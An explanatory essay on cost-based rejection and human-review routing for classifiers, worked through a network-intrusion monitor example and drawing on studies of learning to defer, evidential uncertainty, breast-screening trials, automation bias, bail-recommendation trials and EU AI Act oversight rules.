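If every error costs 1, the expected cost of the most probable answer is one minus its probability. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule as rejecting a case when the top probability is at most $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the review cost and can vary from case to case. With a review cost of 0.2, the machine answers only if it is more than 80% sure. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, so the probabilities need to be accurate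 mainly near the threshold.

Suppose each review costs the company 3 units, which covers the analyst's time and the average cost of the analyst's remaining errors. If a connection is either benign or an intrusion, and $q$ is the probability that it is an intrusion, then allowing it has an expected cost of $20q$ and blocking it has an expected cost of $5(1-q)$. The monitor therefore allows connections with a $q$ below 15%, blocks those above 40%, and sends the rest to the analyst. The lower of the expected costs of allowing and blocking is at most 4, which it reaches when $q$ is 20%, so the monitor would never send a connection to the analyst if a review cost more than 4.

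Mistakes in the costs lead to mistakes in the threshold. *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment* (Canal, Leung and colleagues, 2024) describes a player who has been given $20. She can keep it, or pay it back to open a box that holds either $100 or nothing. An AI system tells her how confident it is that the money is there. Canal and colleagues compare the $80 profit from a full box with the $20 she could keep, and conclude that she should open it when the confidence is above 25%. But the $80 already has the $20 subtracted, so the two figures have different baselines, as in the German loan table. She ends up with $100 or nothing if she opens the box and $20 if she doesn't, so the correct threshold is 20%.

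### Routing alerts A and B

The company could apply Chow's rule to the ordinary expected cost, or to the upper cost, which assigns all the vacuity to the worst class for each action. It could also ignore costs and review every connection with a vacuity above, say, 0.20. The table below shows who decides under each rule when a review costs 3.

| Alert | Cost of allowing an intrusion | Best expected cost | Best upper cost | Vacuity | Expected-cost rule | Upper-cost rule | Vacuity rule |
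|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2.2 | 2.58 | 0.03 | Monitor | Monitor | Monitor |
| B | 20 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 0.30 | Monitor | Analyst | Analyst |
| B | 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.30 | Monitor | Monitor | Analyst |
| A | 40 | 4.0 | 4.10 | 0.03 | Analyst | Analyst | Monitor |

With the usual costs, the monitor allows both alerts if it uses expected cost. If it uses the upper cost, it sends alert B to the analyst, because either action could have a higher expected cost than a review.

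The vacuity rule matches the upper-cost rule in the first two rows, but its choices don't depend on severity. If an intrusion cost only 2, allowing alert B could never cost more than 2, so a review costing 3 would be a waste. If an intrusion cost 40, alert A would need a review despite its 97 units of evidence, because much of that evidence shows that the classes overlap.

Under the model's mean probabilities, sending alert B to the analyst wastes 0.8 units, the difference between 3 and 2.2. Franc and colleagues prove that Chow's rule is optimal when the true class probabilities are known, so the argument for using the upper cost depends on doubts about the model's probabilities. The company can test these doubts by labelling connections similar to alert B. If 10% of them are probes, review has the lowest expected cost when between 14% and 30% are intrusions. The monitor should allow them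 below that range and block them above it.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) finds that Chow's rule does not give the best balance of errors and refusals when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. It proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, the monitor could use a stricter threshold for connections it classifies as benign if its errors there are more common than its estimated probabilities imply.

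### Choosing a threshold from labelled cases

Coverage is the share of cases that the machine decides without review. Franc and colleagues call the average loss on those decisions the selective risk. Raising the threshold for review usually increases both, and measuring them on a calibration set shows by how much.

Suppose the company has 1,000 labelled connections and groups them by best upper cost, the lower of the upper costs for allowing and blocking:

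| Best upper cost | Connections | Total actual cost if the monitor decides | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 600 | 120 | 0.2 |
| 1 to 2 | 200 | 240 | 1.2 |
| 2 to 3 | 100 | 250 | 2.5 |
| 3 to 4 | 60 | 150 | 2.5 |
| Above 4 | 40 | 180 | 4.5 |

The company can then compare thresholds:

| The monitor decides if the best upper cost is | Coverage | Average cost of its decisions | Total cost, with reviews at 3 each |
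|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 60% | 0.20 | 1,320 |
| Below 2 | 80% | 0.45 | 960 |
| Below 3 | 90% | 0.68 | 910 |
| Below 4 | 96% | 0.79 | 880 |
| Anything | 100% | 0.94 | 940 |

A threshold of 4 has the lowest total cost, even though a review costs only 3, because the upper cost assumes the worst about missing evidence. Connections with upper costs between 3 and 4 actually cost 2.5 on average, which is less than a review. Alert B still goes to the analyst because its lowest upper cost is 5.0, which is above the threshold.

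This choice is fragile because it depends on only 60 connections. If the monitor had wrongly allowed two more intrusions among them, the average cost of the 60 connections would have been 3.2, and a threshold of 3 would have been better.

A company may prefer to set a target directly. It would choose a threshold of 3 to keep the average cost of the monitor's decisions at or below 0.7, or 4 to get at least 96% coverage. Franc and colleagues prove that these goals and Chow's original one all lead to the same kind of rule when the class probabilities are known. The machine decides every case in which the expected cost of the best action is below some cut-off.

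When the target applies to the average cost, the cut-off for individual decisions is usually higher than the target, because decisions with low expected costs offset those with high ones. The target of 0.7 lets the monitor decide connections with an expected cost of 2.5. To reach a target of exactly 0.75, it would also have to decide 37 of the next 60 connections, chosen at random if they all had the same expected cost. Choosing at random is optimal in theory, but the company might find it hard to defend after an intrusion.

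Any score that ranks cases in the same order as expected loss would work equally well. Vacuity and entropy generally don't rank them in that order when some errors are worse than others.

Chow showed that when all errors are equally serious and the probabilities are correct, the error rate can be calculated without labels from how the refusal rate changes with the threshold. Suppose a machine accepts cases with an error probability of up to 10%, and raising this limit to 12% lets it accept another 5% of all cases. The machine will get 10% to 12% of the added cases wrong, so errors will rise by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points. If labelled cases show a rise of 1.5 points instead, the probabilities are wrong near the threshold.

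The company should choose the threshold on one set of cases and check it on another. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026), a study of AI systems that answer biomedical questions from retrieved documents, follows this procedure. For each target coverage, it sets a threshold on the training data, applies it to held-out questions, and reports the actual coverage. If the monitor's coverage turned out to be 85% instead of the planned 96%, the analyst would receive almost four times as many connections as expected.

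Some companies won't be able to agree on costs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes replacing the cost table with limits on how often the classifier may refuse to classify a case. These limits control the analyst's workload, but they can't show whether the reviewed cases were worth the analyst's time.

### More cases than the analyst can review

When analysts are short of time, the most uncertain cases aren't always the best ones to review. What matters is how much a review would reduce the expected cost. Suppose these three connections are waiting:

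| Connection | Expected cost if the monitor decides | Expected cost of errors after review | Saving | Minutes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar pattern that is an intrusion one time in five | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 10 |
| A new type of device | 2.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 10 |
| A large transfer to a known partner | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 |

The familiar pattern has the highest expected cost, but reviewing it saves little because benign connections and intrusions look alike to the analyst. Reviewing the new device saves more than four times as much. If many connections of each kind are waiting, the analyst should review the transfers first, since an hour of reviewing them saves 18 units, compared with 10.8 for new devices.

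The monitor has to choose which connections to send before the rest of the day's traffic arrives. It could use past traffic to set a minimum saving per minute of review, so that the connections above it would fill the analyst's day, and send only those. On a quiet day, it can lower the minimum, as long as each review still saves more than the analyst's time costs.

Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, build a general method on the same idea. They consider a cheap model backed by an oracle, which could be a stronger model or a human expert, and they assume that the oracle knows the true class probabilities. They divide the model's expected loss into an irreducible part $I$, which even the oracle would incur, and a reducible part $R$, which the oracle would remove. The system can predict, consult the oracle for a fee $\alpha$, or abstain at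 a fixed penalty $\beta$:

$$\text{predict: } I + R, \qquad \text{consult: } I + \alpha, \qquad \text{abstain: } \beta$$

Consulting the oracle is better than predicting only if $R$ is greater than $\alpha$. When $I$ is high, consulting it helps little, and it may be better for the system to abstain, for example by asking for clarification.

One label per case isn't enough to separate the two parts, just as it isn't enough to distinguish alert A's Dirichlet distribution from alert B's. Suppose the monitor gives each connection in a group a 50% chance of being benign. Review can remove most of the loss if five experts agree on each connection, labeling half the connections benign and half intrusions, but not if the experts disagree about every connection.

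Peale and colleagues therefore use a calibration set with several independent labels for each case. They group the cases by predicted class and confidence, and average the labels of each case to estimate its true class probabilities. They then calculate the average $I$ and $R$ for each group and choose whichever of the three options has the lowest loss. Losses are used only in this last step, so the company could change its severities without retraining anything. But the method underestimates $I$ when there are too few labels per case, because a few experts can agree by chance.

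They also prove that the router's expected cost is at most $B\epsilon$ above that of the best router that uses only the model's predictions, where $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\epsilon$ measures the error in the estimated mixture of class probabilities. For the monitor, with $B = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, this bound is 1 unit per connection. That is a weak guarantee for alert B, where the disputed difference is only 0.8.

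On artificial data, the method clearly beat a router that ranks cases by total uncertainty. Peale and colleagues then tested it on three datasets: CIFAR-10H, which has about 47 human labels per photograph, and SNLI and ChaosNLI, which contain human judgements about whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers divided each predicted class into ten groups by confidence.

The new router did much better than total uncertainty on the original models, many of which were poorly calibrated. Most of this advantage disappeared once the researchers calibrated the models. Cases with high total loss tended to have high irreducible loss, and most methods came close to the best result possible with those groups. A company should therefore calibrate its classifier before it invests in a more complicated router.

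Peale and colleagues' router kept its advantage when the loss changed. They compared it with a separate model trained to predict the reducible loss under cross-entropy. That model matched or beat the router on cross-entropy, but on SNLI it got worse as the loss became less like cross-entropy. This matters for a company that expects to revise its cost table. But the classifiers in these tests were not evidential, and the "oracle" was the full distribution of human labels, so the tests did not account for mistakes by individual reviewers.

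### Learning to defer

Chow's rule with a fixed review cost treats the analyst as equally good at everything, but an analyst may recognise new devices easily and still miss slow scans. Learning to defer uses past human decisions to predict where the person will do well. *No Need for Learning to Defer* (2025) traces the approach to Madras and colleagues (2018) and describes it as training a model to choose between making a prediction and deferring to a human. A common version has a classifier that makes predictions and a rejector that decides when to defer. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) attributes this version to Mozannar and Sontag (2020), among others.

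With costs included, the rule for an input $x$ becomes

$$\min_a C(a) > t + H(x)$$

where $t$ is the cost of the analyst's time and $H(x)$ is the expected cost of the analyst's errors on cases like $x$. Chow's rule with a review cost of 3 is the special case in which $t + H(x)$ is always 3.

Suppose the analyst's time costs 1 per review. For a new device, the monitor's best action has an expected cost of 2.2 and the analyst's errors cost 0.5 on average, so a review costs 1.5. For a slow scan, the monitor's best action has an expected cost of 3.5 and the analyst's errors cost 4.0 on average, so a review costs 5.0. The fixed rule leaves the device to the monitor and sends the scan to the analyst, for a total expected cost of 7.2. Learning to defer does the opposite, for a total of 5.0.

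This advantage exists only if the measurements show where the analyst is stronger or weaker. The company also needs enough recorded decisions with known outcomes, including some on connections that the monitor would normally handle alone. For a team with uniform skills or few records, a threshold is simpler and probably just as good.

Pearson (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, describes further obstacles. Many methods need every expert's decision on every training case, which is expensive or impossible to obtain. Research also tends to maximise accuracy without considering that some errors are worse than others or how many cases people can handle. The learned estimates of who does better can become wrong when attackers change their behaviour or experts gain experience.

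*No Need for Learning to Defer* suggests a way to avoid retraining when the team changes. It uses conformal prediction to give each case a set of plausible classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and bases deferral on this set rather than on a trained rejector. Its tests use photographs from CIFAR10-H and skin images from HAM10000.

Unfamiliar attacks are a bigger problem for learning to defer, because it has to extrapolate both the monitor's errors and the analyst's. One of Pearson's two methods measures how densely past data surrounds each case, sends unfamiliar cases straight to people, and uses learning to defer to assign the familiar ones. Pearson reports that both methods outperformed existing ones at detecting financial fraud, particularly when the data changed. An evidential monitor could use vacuity instead of density if tests had shown that unfamiliar traffic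 gets high vacuity.

Limits on workload make it necessary to consider all the waiting cases together. Suppose analysts X and Y each have time for one review:

| | Expected cost of X's errors | Expected cost of Y's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Connection 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Connection 2 | 0.6 | 3.0 |

X is better at both. If the company assigns connection 1 first, X takes it and Y gets connection 2, for a total of 3.5. Giving connection 1 to Y and connection 2 to X reduces the total to 1.3. The 2024 paper on workload constraints proposes assigning cases jointly in this way, weighting different errors differently, and Pearson also optimises assignments under capacity limits.

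Both studies test their systems on fraud detection with simulated experts. Simulation lets the researchers vary the experts' skills and workloads freely, but real analysts may be less consistent and have strengths that are harder to predict.

### Evidential rejection in medical images

In one of the earliest practical tests of evidential rejection, Ghesu, Georgescu and colleagues (2019) trained networks with the squared-error evidential loss to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays (*Quantifying and Leveraging Classification Uncertainty for Chest Radiograph Assessment*). They rejected the images with the highest vacuity and flagged them for manual processing.

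One test used 565 images from a cancer-screening trial. Two radiologists read each image, and the final label was the majority vote among their two readings and the original label. For the images the network kept, the table gives the chance that it ranked a random image with the abnormality above a random image without it. The average covers five kinds of abnormality.

| Share of images rejected | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
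|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarring | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Cardiac abnormalities | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Average | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

An earlier, non-evidential network averaged 0.85 without rejecting any images, so nearly all of the improvement came from rejection. Rejecting half the images raised the score by 0.12 for scarring but only by 0.03 for cardiac abnormalities, so whether the improvement is worth the work depends on the abnormality.

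These results don't show that vacuity is better than an ordinary probability for choosing which images to reject. With two classes and no evidence for the less likely one, that class's mean probability is exactly half the vacuity, so the two measures rank images the same way. Two of the four example images in Ghesu and colleagues' paper fit this relation, one with a vacuity of 0.90 and a probability of 0.45, and the other with 0.11 and 0.05.

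In a longer follow-up, *Quantifying and Leveraging Predictive Uncertainty for Medical Image Assessment*, Ghesu, Georgescu and colleagues (2020) compared the two approaches and concluded that probability alone doesn't work well for rejection. But they took the probabilities from the older network, rejecting cases near 0.5, and the vacuity from their own evidential network. The difference could therefore come from the training, or from a poor choice of 0.5 as the centre. A fairer test would rank the same evidential network's predictions by probability and by vacuity.

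The follow-up also covers other kinds of medical image. When the network had to distinguish left from right kidneys in 3,390 ultrasound images, rejecting 20% raised the same score from 0.972 to 0.991. For small brain tumours, the score rose from 0.88 without rejection to 0.925 at 50% coverage and 0.96 at 20% coverage. People would have to read four out of every five images to get the highest score. The test set also contained only 16 patients.

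Ghesu and colleagues also asked four radiologists to relabel 689 images from a second collection. For fluid around the lungs, average vacuity was 0.41 where the radiologists changed the original label and 0.16 where they kept it. Software had extracted the original labels from written reports, so some changes corrected the software's mistakes rather than a doctor's. Others involved poor images or subtle signs of disease. If vacuity is high on images that people also find difficult, human review may help less than the network's error rate suggests.

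*Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (2025) reviews later approaches, including a Bayesian network that estimates its uncertainty when distinguishing COVID-19, pneumonia and normal lungs.

### Rejection under attack

An attacker can try to cause an error that the classifier is confident about, so that no one reviews it. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) developed evidential adversarial training (EV-AT) to prevent this in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*. For each training image, the method searches for the small pixel changes that most distort the logarithms of the Dirichlet parameters. It then penalises the network for the difference between the original and altered parameters. Because the method uses logarithms, a change from 10 to 20 counts as much as a change from 100 to 200.

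Sournac and colleagues prove that if no parameter's logarithm changes by more than 0.1, for example, no mean probability can rise by more than about 22%. The expected cost of allowing alert A could then rise from 2.2 to at most 2.7, still below the review cost. Training encourages small changes but doesn't guarantee them, so the company would have to measure how far an attack can move the parameters.

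The researchers compared EV-AT with six other training methods on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, using the same networks, training budgets and attacks for each method and three random seeds. Their main measure is the share of all cases that the classifier accepts and gets wrong, averaged over all coverage levels, so lower is better. On CIFAR10 with the larger network, averaged over ordinary and attacked images, EV-AT scored 6.52 and was 71.84% accurate. TRADES-AWP, the best earlier method for combining accuracy with good rejection, scored 7.68 and was 70.29% accurate.

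Higher accuracy improves this measure even if the classifier is no better at identifying its errors. With the simplest image augmentation, however, EV-AT had a better score than TRADES-AWP (10.70 against 11.26) despite being slightly less accurate on attacked images (55.38% against 55.85%), so it must have been better at identifying its errors.

The evidential loss seems to contribute to this, because replacing it with cross-entropy worsened the score from 6.67 to 7.88 in one comparison. Removing the penalty on differences between original and altered images hurt performance far more, cutting accuracy from 71.51% to 20.11%.

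Rejection under attack can still require a lot of human work. To keep the error rate at 5%, three of the earlier methods could accept only 18% to 26% of attacked images. EV-AT could accept more, but it has to recognise small changes to familiar images, which is a different task from recognising a new kind of attack. It also rejects images by the entropy of the mean probabilities, which can't separate alerts A and B.

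### Tests with unequal costs

The scores that Ghesu and colleagues report for their medical-image experiments count a missed tumour the same as a false alarm, and Sournac and colleagues count every wrong label equally in the main EV-AT experiments. The fraud-detection studies give some errors more weight than others, but they use simulated experts.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Optimizing machine learning decisions with prediction uncertainty* describes a project closer to the monitor's problem. The team combined uncertainty estimates with a model of the application's error costs and demonstrated its algorithms on cyber security and image analysis. The project summary doesn't report how much the algorithms saved. We have found no 2025 or 2026 test of evidential routing with human labels, whether severities are equal or unequal.

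## Does human review lower the risk?

A routing rule takes doubtful connections away from the monitor, but the company still pays for whatever the analyst decides about them. Its average cost per connection is

$$C_{\text{system}} = \kappa\, C_M + (1-\kappa)\,(t + C_H)$$

where $\kappa$ is coverage, $C_M$ is the average cost of the monitor's own decisions, $t$ is the cost of the analyst's time per review, and $C_H$ is the average cost of the analyst's errors on the reviewed connections.

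With a threshold of 4, the monitor decides 960 of the 1,000 labelled connections at a total cost of 760 and leaves 40 to the analyst. If each review adds 1 for the analyst's time and an average of 2 for remaining errors, the total is 880, compared with 940 if the monitor decides everything. But if the analyst's errors average 4.5 per connection, as the monitor's would have on those 40, the total is 980. Review lowers the total cost only if the analyst's errors average less than 3.5 per connection.

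The average cost of the monitor's own decisions is 0.79 in all these cases, so a bound on that cost can't show whether review helps. A company could meet any such bound by sending every connection to the analyst.

Bounding the sum requires a limit on the analyst's errors too. Without data on the analyst, the only safe limit is the worst severity, 20. At a threshold of 4, the total for the 1,000 connections is then at most $760 + 40 \times 21 = 1{,}600$. At a threshold of 1, the monitor's decisions contribute only 120, but the analyst reviews 400 connections and the limit on the total rises to 8,520. A stricter threshold for the monitor therefore weakens the guarantee for the whole system, unless the company has measured how well the analyst does.

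### Cases that are hard for both

The analyst also needs to be measured on the connections the monitor refers, because these differ from ordinary traffic. Suppose 15% of the referred connections are intrusions. An analyst who misses 5% of those intrusions adds an average of 0.15 units of error per review. If the same analyst misses 40% of them because they are harder to detect, the average rises to 1.2 units.

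Breast screening gives some idea of how far human and machine errors overlap. Interval cancers are those found between screening rounds, after radiologists have cleared the woman's X-ray. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, a retrospective study of 1,254 cancers, an AI system gave its highest risk score to 92.7% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, but to only 40.0% of the interval cancers.

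Part of this gap is unrelated to difficulty, because some interval cancers were probably not visible at screening. But in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite retrospective studies in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers already showed highly suspicious signs on the earlier image. The 40.0% is also partly encouraging, because the system flagged many cancers that people had missed.

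A second human reader doesn't remove the problem. Even with two readers for each image, Germany's screening programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. For the monitor, the most promising remedy is probably giving the analyst information the network lacks, such as the maintenance calendar.

### What a longer queue does

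With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the analyst would review about 50,000 connections per million. At five minutes each, those reviews would take about 4,200 hours, or more than two years of one person's work. The company would have to hire more analysts or accept faster reviews, which would probably lead to more errors.

$C_H$, the cost per review, looks like a constant in the equation, but in practice it may rise as coverage falls. A threshold of 3 sends 100 of the 1,000 labelled connections to review. If the longer queue raises the cost per review from 3 to 3.5, the total rises from 910 to 960, which is worse than having no review.

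The rarity of real attacks may affect an analyst's accuracy as much as the number of referrals does. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists reading hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. An analyst who finds one new intrusion in every 850 referrals has a similar job, and their attention probably slips at times. Routing can also remove easy cases, which leaves a higher proportion of real attacks in the queue. The analyst then sees more ambiguous cases in a row, with fewer routine ones to provide a rest. In either situation, the company should measure the analyst's errors on the actual queue, at the actual pace.

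### Following the machine, or ignoring it

Reviewers who see the machine's answer may rely on it too much (automation bias) or too little (algorithm aversion), and either error can be fatal. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes this as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected the ship's combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

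Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point, surveyed in 2025, with 702 members of the public in nine countries, surveyed in 2022. They limited the public sample to people aged 25 or under who had attended university. Participants had to decide within 10 or 7 seconds whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They gave a first answer, received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

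The main analysis covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch when the advice was correct | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row includes only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI, and attitudes toward it. The cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice.

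It is doubtful that the 44.4% and 45.1% reflect algorithm aversion and show that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice, as Kahn and colleagues conclude. The analysis seems to include trials where the advice agreed with the participant's first answer. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, which makes about 524 trials, very close to the 516 in the analysis. Someone who was right from the start had no reason to switch, but would still count as averse. This probably happened often, because the cadets scored 77% in practice.

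The result for automation bias is stronger. The difference between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores. This adjustment matters because the public scored only 52% in practice, barely better than guessing, and a person who is guessing may be wise to take advice. However, the surveys were three years apart, and AI tools became much more common in that time, so the experiment can't show that military training caused the difference.

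If these rates applied to the monitor's analyst, which is a big assumption, they would noticeably increase the risk. Suppose the monitor suggests allowing every referred connection and 15% of them are intrusions. If the analyst follows 8.3% of the wrong suggestions, that adds about 0.25 units of risk per review, and following 18.2% of them adds 0.55.

The experiment measured only mistakes people made after receiving advice, not failures to act when a system gives no warning. A routing system creates many opportunities for that kind of failure, because the analyst never looks at the connections the monitor handles alone. Reliable automation may make matters worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied.

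### Measuring errors that nobody sees

A company may never learn what a blocked connection was, and judges face the same difficulty with bail. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides at a first hearing whether an arrested person must deposit money to go free or can leave on a signature. If the judge requires money, nobody finds out what the person would have done if released on a signature.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) develops a way around this problem and applies it to a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment. This scoring formula uses a person's age and criminal history to recommend cash bail or release. The judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases.

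A false negative here is a release followed by a new crime, and a false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have offended. If a false negative costs 1 and a false positive costs $\ell$, the average cost of a way of deciding is

$$R = p_{\text{FN}} + \ell\, p_{\text{FP}}$$

where each $p$ is a share of all cases. With the monitor's costs for intrusions and benign connections, $\ell$ would be $5/20 = 0.25$.

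The change in the number of false positives can be calculated even though the false positives themselves cannot be observed. Because of randomisation, both groups have the same share of people who would not offend if released, apart from chance differences. Each of these people is either correctly released, which the court can observe, or wrongly detained, which is a false positive. Suppose the judge releases 75 of every 100 people in each group, and 20 of those released offend without the recommendation but only 17 with it. Correct releases rise from 55 to 58, so false positives must fall by three.

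Comparing the formula with the judge is harder because the formula never decided cases alone. The court knows what the formula would have recommended in every case. When the judge released someone from whom the formula would have required money, the person's later behaviour shows which was right. But when the judge required money from someone the formula would have released, no one knows how that person would have behaved without the requirement. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest difference in cost between the two that these missing outcomes could produce, using both halves of the trial to narrow the range.

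The monitor's cost table shows how wide such a range can be. Suppose the analyst blocked 10 connections that the monitor would have allowed. If all 10 were benign, blocking them cost 50 units and allowing them would have cost nothing. If all 10 were intrusions, blocking them cost nothing and allowing them would have cost 200 units. The monitor's decisions could therefore be anywhere from 50 units better to 200 units worse than the analyst's. The company could narrow this range by investigating some of the blocked connections.

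The interim data from Dane County cover 1,891 first arrests. Seeing the formula's recommendation increased the judge's agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change the overall error rate, false negatives or false positives. On its own, the formula would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge.

Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the formula alone performs worse than the judge, but this depends on how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative. For new crimes, the data clearly favour the judge only if a false positive is at least 1.78 times as bad. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) put this ratio at 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crimes. At the monitor's ratio of 0.25, none of the three comparisons would clearly favour either the judge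 or the formula. The formula alone was not clearly better at any ratio they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

They also looked for the cases in which the judge should follow the formula. This is a routing problem, and they break down the loss much as the whole-system equation does, starting with the loss from the judge alone and adding the change in the cases that the formula would decide. They know that change only within a range, so their rule assigns a type of case to the formula only if the formula would do better even at the unfavourable end of the range. The best rule assigned it only the cases of people with both high scores and a warning for violence, and lowered the worst-case error rate by just 0.4 percentage points.

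The trial is limited because its interim data cover about 40% of the enrolled cases, all from one county. The method also scores each decision by what the person would have done if released, and does not account for whether cash bail would have prevented a crime. For the monitor, this would be like counting every blocked intrusion as harmless even if the intruder got in another way.

The lack of improvement is not unusual. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Combinations tended to do well where people were better than the AI and badly where the AI was better. But few of the experiments divided the work between person and machine in advance, so the results are better evidence about giving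 advice than about routing.

### A trial where routing worked

The best evidence for routing comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial of more than 105,000 women. A computer randomly assigned each woman's X-ray images either to standard reading by two radiologists without AI or to reading supported by an AI system. The system scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

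*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. This rate is a good measure of the whole system because it counts cancers the radiologists missed and those the AI system scored too low. The detection rate and workload come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the field.

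| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Change in reading workload | −44.2% | – |

The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers under the AI procedure, and it did. The results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so they don't prove a reduction. Even an equal rate would be valuable, because the AI procedure required 44% less reading.

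Finding more cancers can also lead to unnecessary treatment, which the detection rate doesn't measure. In an earlier analysis of about 80,000 women in the trial, Lång and colleagues counted 60 cancers still confined to where they started in the AI group, against 38 in the standard group. Some cancers of this kind might never have caused harm.

At least one radiologist read every examination in MASAI, so the machine never decided alone. The trial therefore supports using a score to distribute human effort, which is a weaker claim than the one the monitor depends on. The AI system also marked suspicious areas on the images, in addition to determining the number of readers, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from routing.

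The Norwegian study estimates what would happen if nobody read the low-risk images. Excluding examinations with scores of 1 to 5 would have reduced the number to read by 54% and the false alarms by 38.7%, but it would also have missed 15 of the 949 cancers that radiologists had found. The same group included 74 of the 305 interval cancers. Radiologists had missed these, but automation would remove any chance of finding such cancers in future. The 54% may not apply to ordinary screening, where the proportion of cancers is far lower than in this sample.

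The results of a successful trial also apply to a particular version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares version 1.7 of the system, which MASAI used, with version 2.1. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and the newer one to 93.5%. Even if this is an improvement, it changes which women get a second reader. A company that retrains its monitor would need to check the threshold again for the same reason.

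### What should the reviewer see?

For alert B, the monitor could show the analyst its suggested class, its evidence, the severity of a mistake, or only the connection itself. The suggestion "benign, 80%" gives the analyst an answer to agree with. Evidence of 7, 0 and 0 shows how little supports that answer, although the analyst would need training to read the numbers. Severity doesn't suggest a class. An analyst who knows that the connection leads to the payroll database can take more time over it, but might also block too much.

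Kahn and colleagues tested something close to a display of uncertainty by describing half of the advisers as extensively tested and the other half as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials with the well-tested advisers and 4.6% with the others, while the public did so in 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated. But they had randomised the accuracy of the advice, so the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The experiment shows that trained people respond to a confidence label, so a misleading label could do harm. The label also described the adviser in general, whereas vacuity varies from case to case.

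In the airport study of the MAST scorecard, officers who saw match probabilities were no more accurate than those who did not, so showing a probability doesn't guarantee better decisions.

The screening trials differed in what radiologists saw. In MASAI, radiologists saw the risk score from the start but read each image once before looking at the AI system's marks. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, they did not see the AI results while reading. In that study, one radiologist plus AI found about as many cancers as the standard two radiologists (a ratio of 1.04). Both arrangements worked, but the studies addressed different questions, so they can't show which display is better.

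The monitor could sensibly start by showing the analyst the connection and the severity, recording a judgement, and only then revealing the suggested class and the evidence. This takes longer, but it preserves an independent opinion and shows how often the machine's answer changes it. The company could then test the display as Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the bail recommendation, by showing the evidence for a random half of the referrals and comparing the costs. The comparison would work even though the true class of many blocked connections is unknown, but it would be less reliable if analysts applied what they learned from one referral to later ones.

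### What the law asks of oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Once those duties apply, providers will have to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. A company's network monitor may well fall outside the high-risk category, but the list is still a reasonable guide to what an analyst needs.

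Article 14 doesn't set a maximum error rate for the person who oversees the system. A company could give its analyst a clear screen, a warning about automation bias and a button to override the monitor, and the analyst's errors on referred connections could still do more harm than the monitor's would have.
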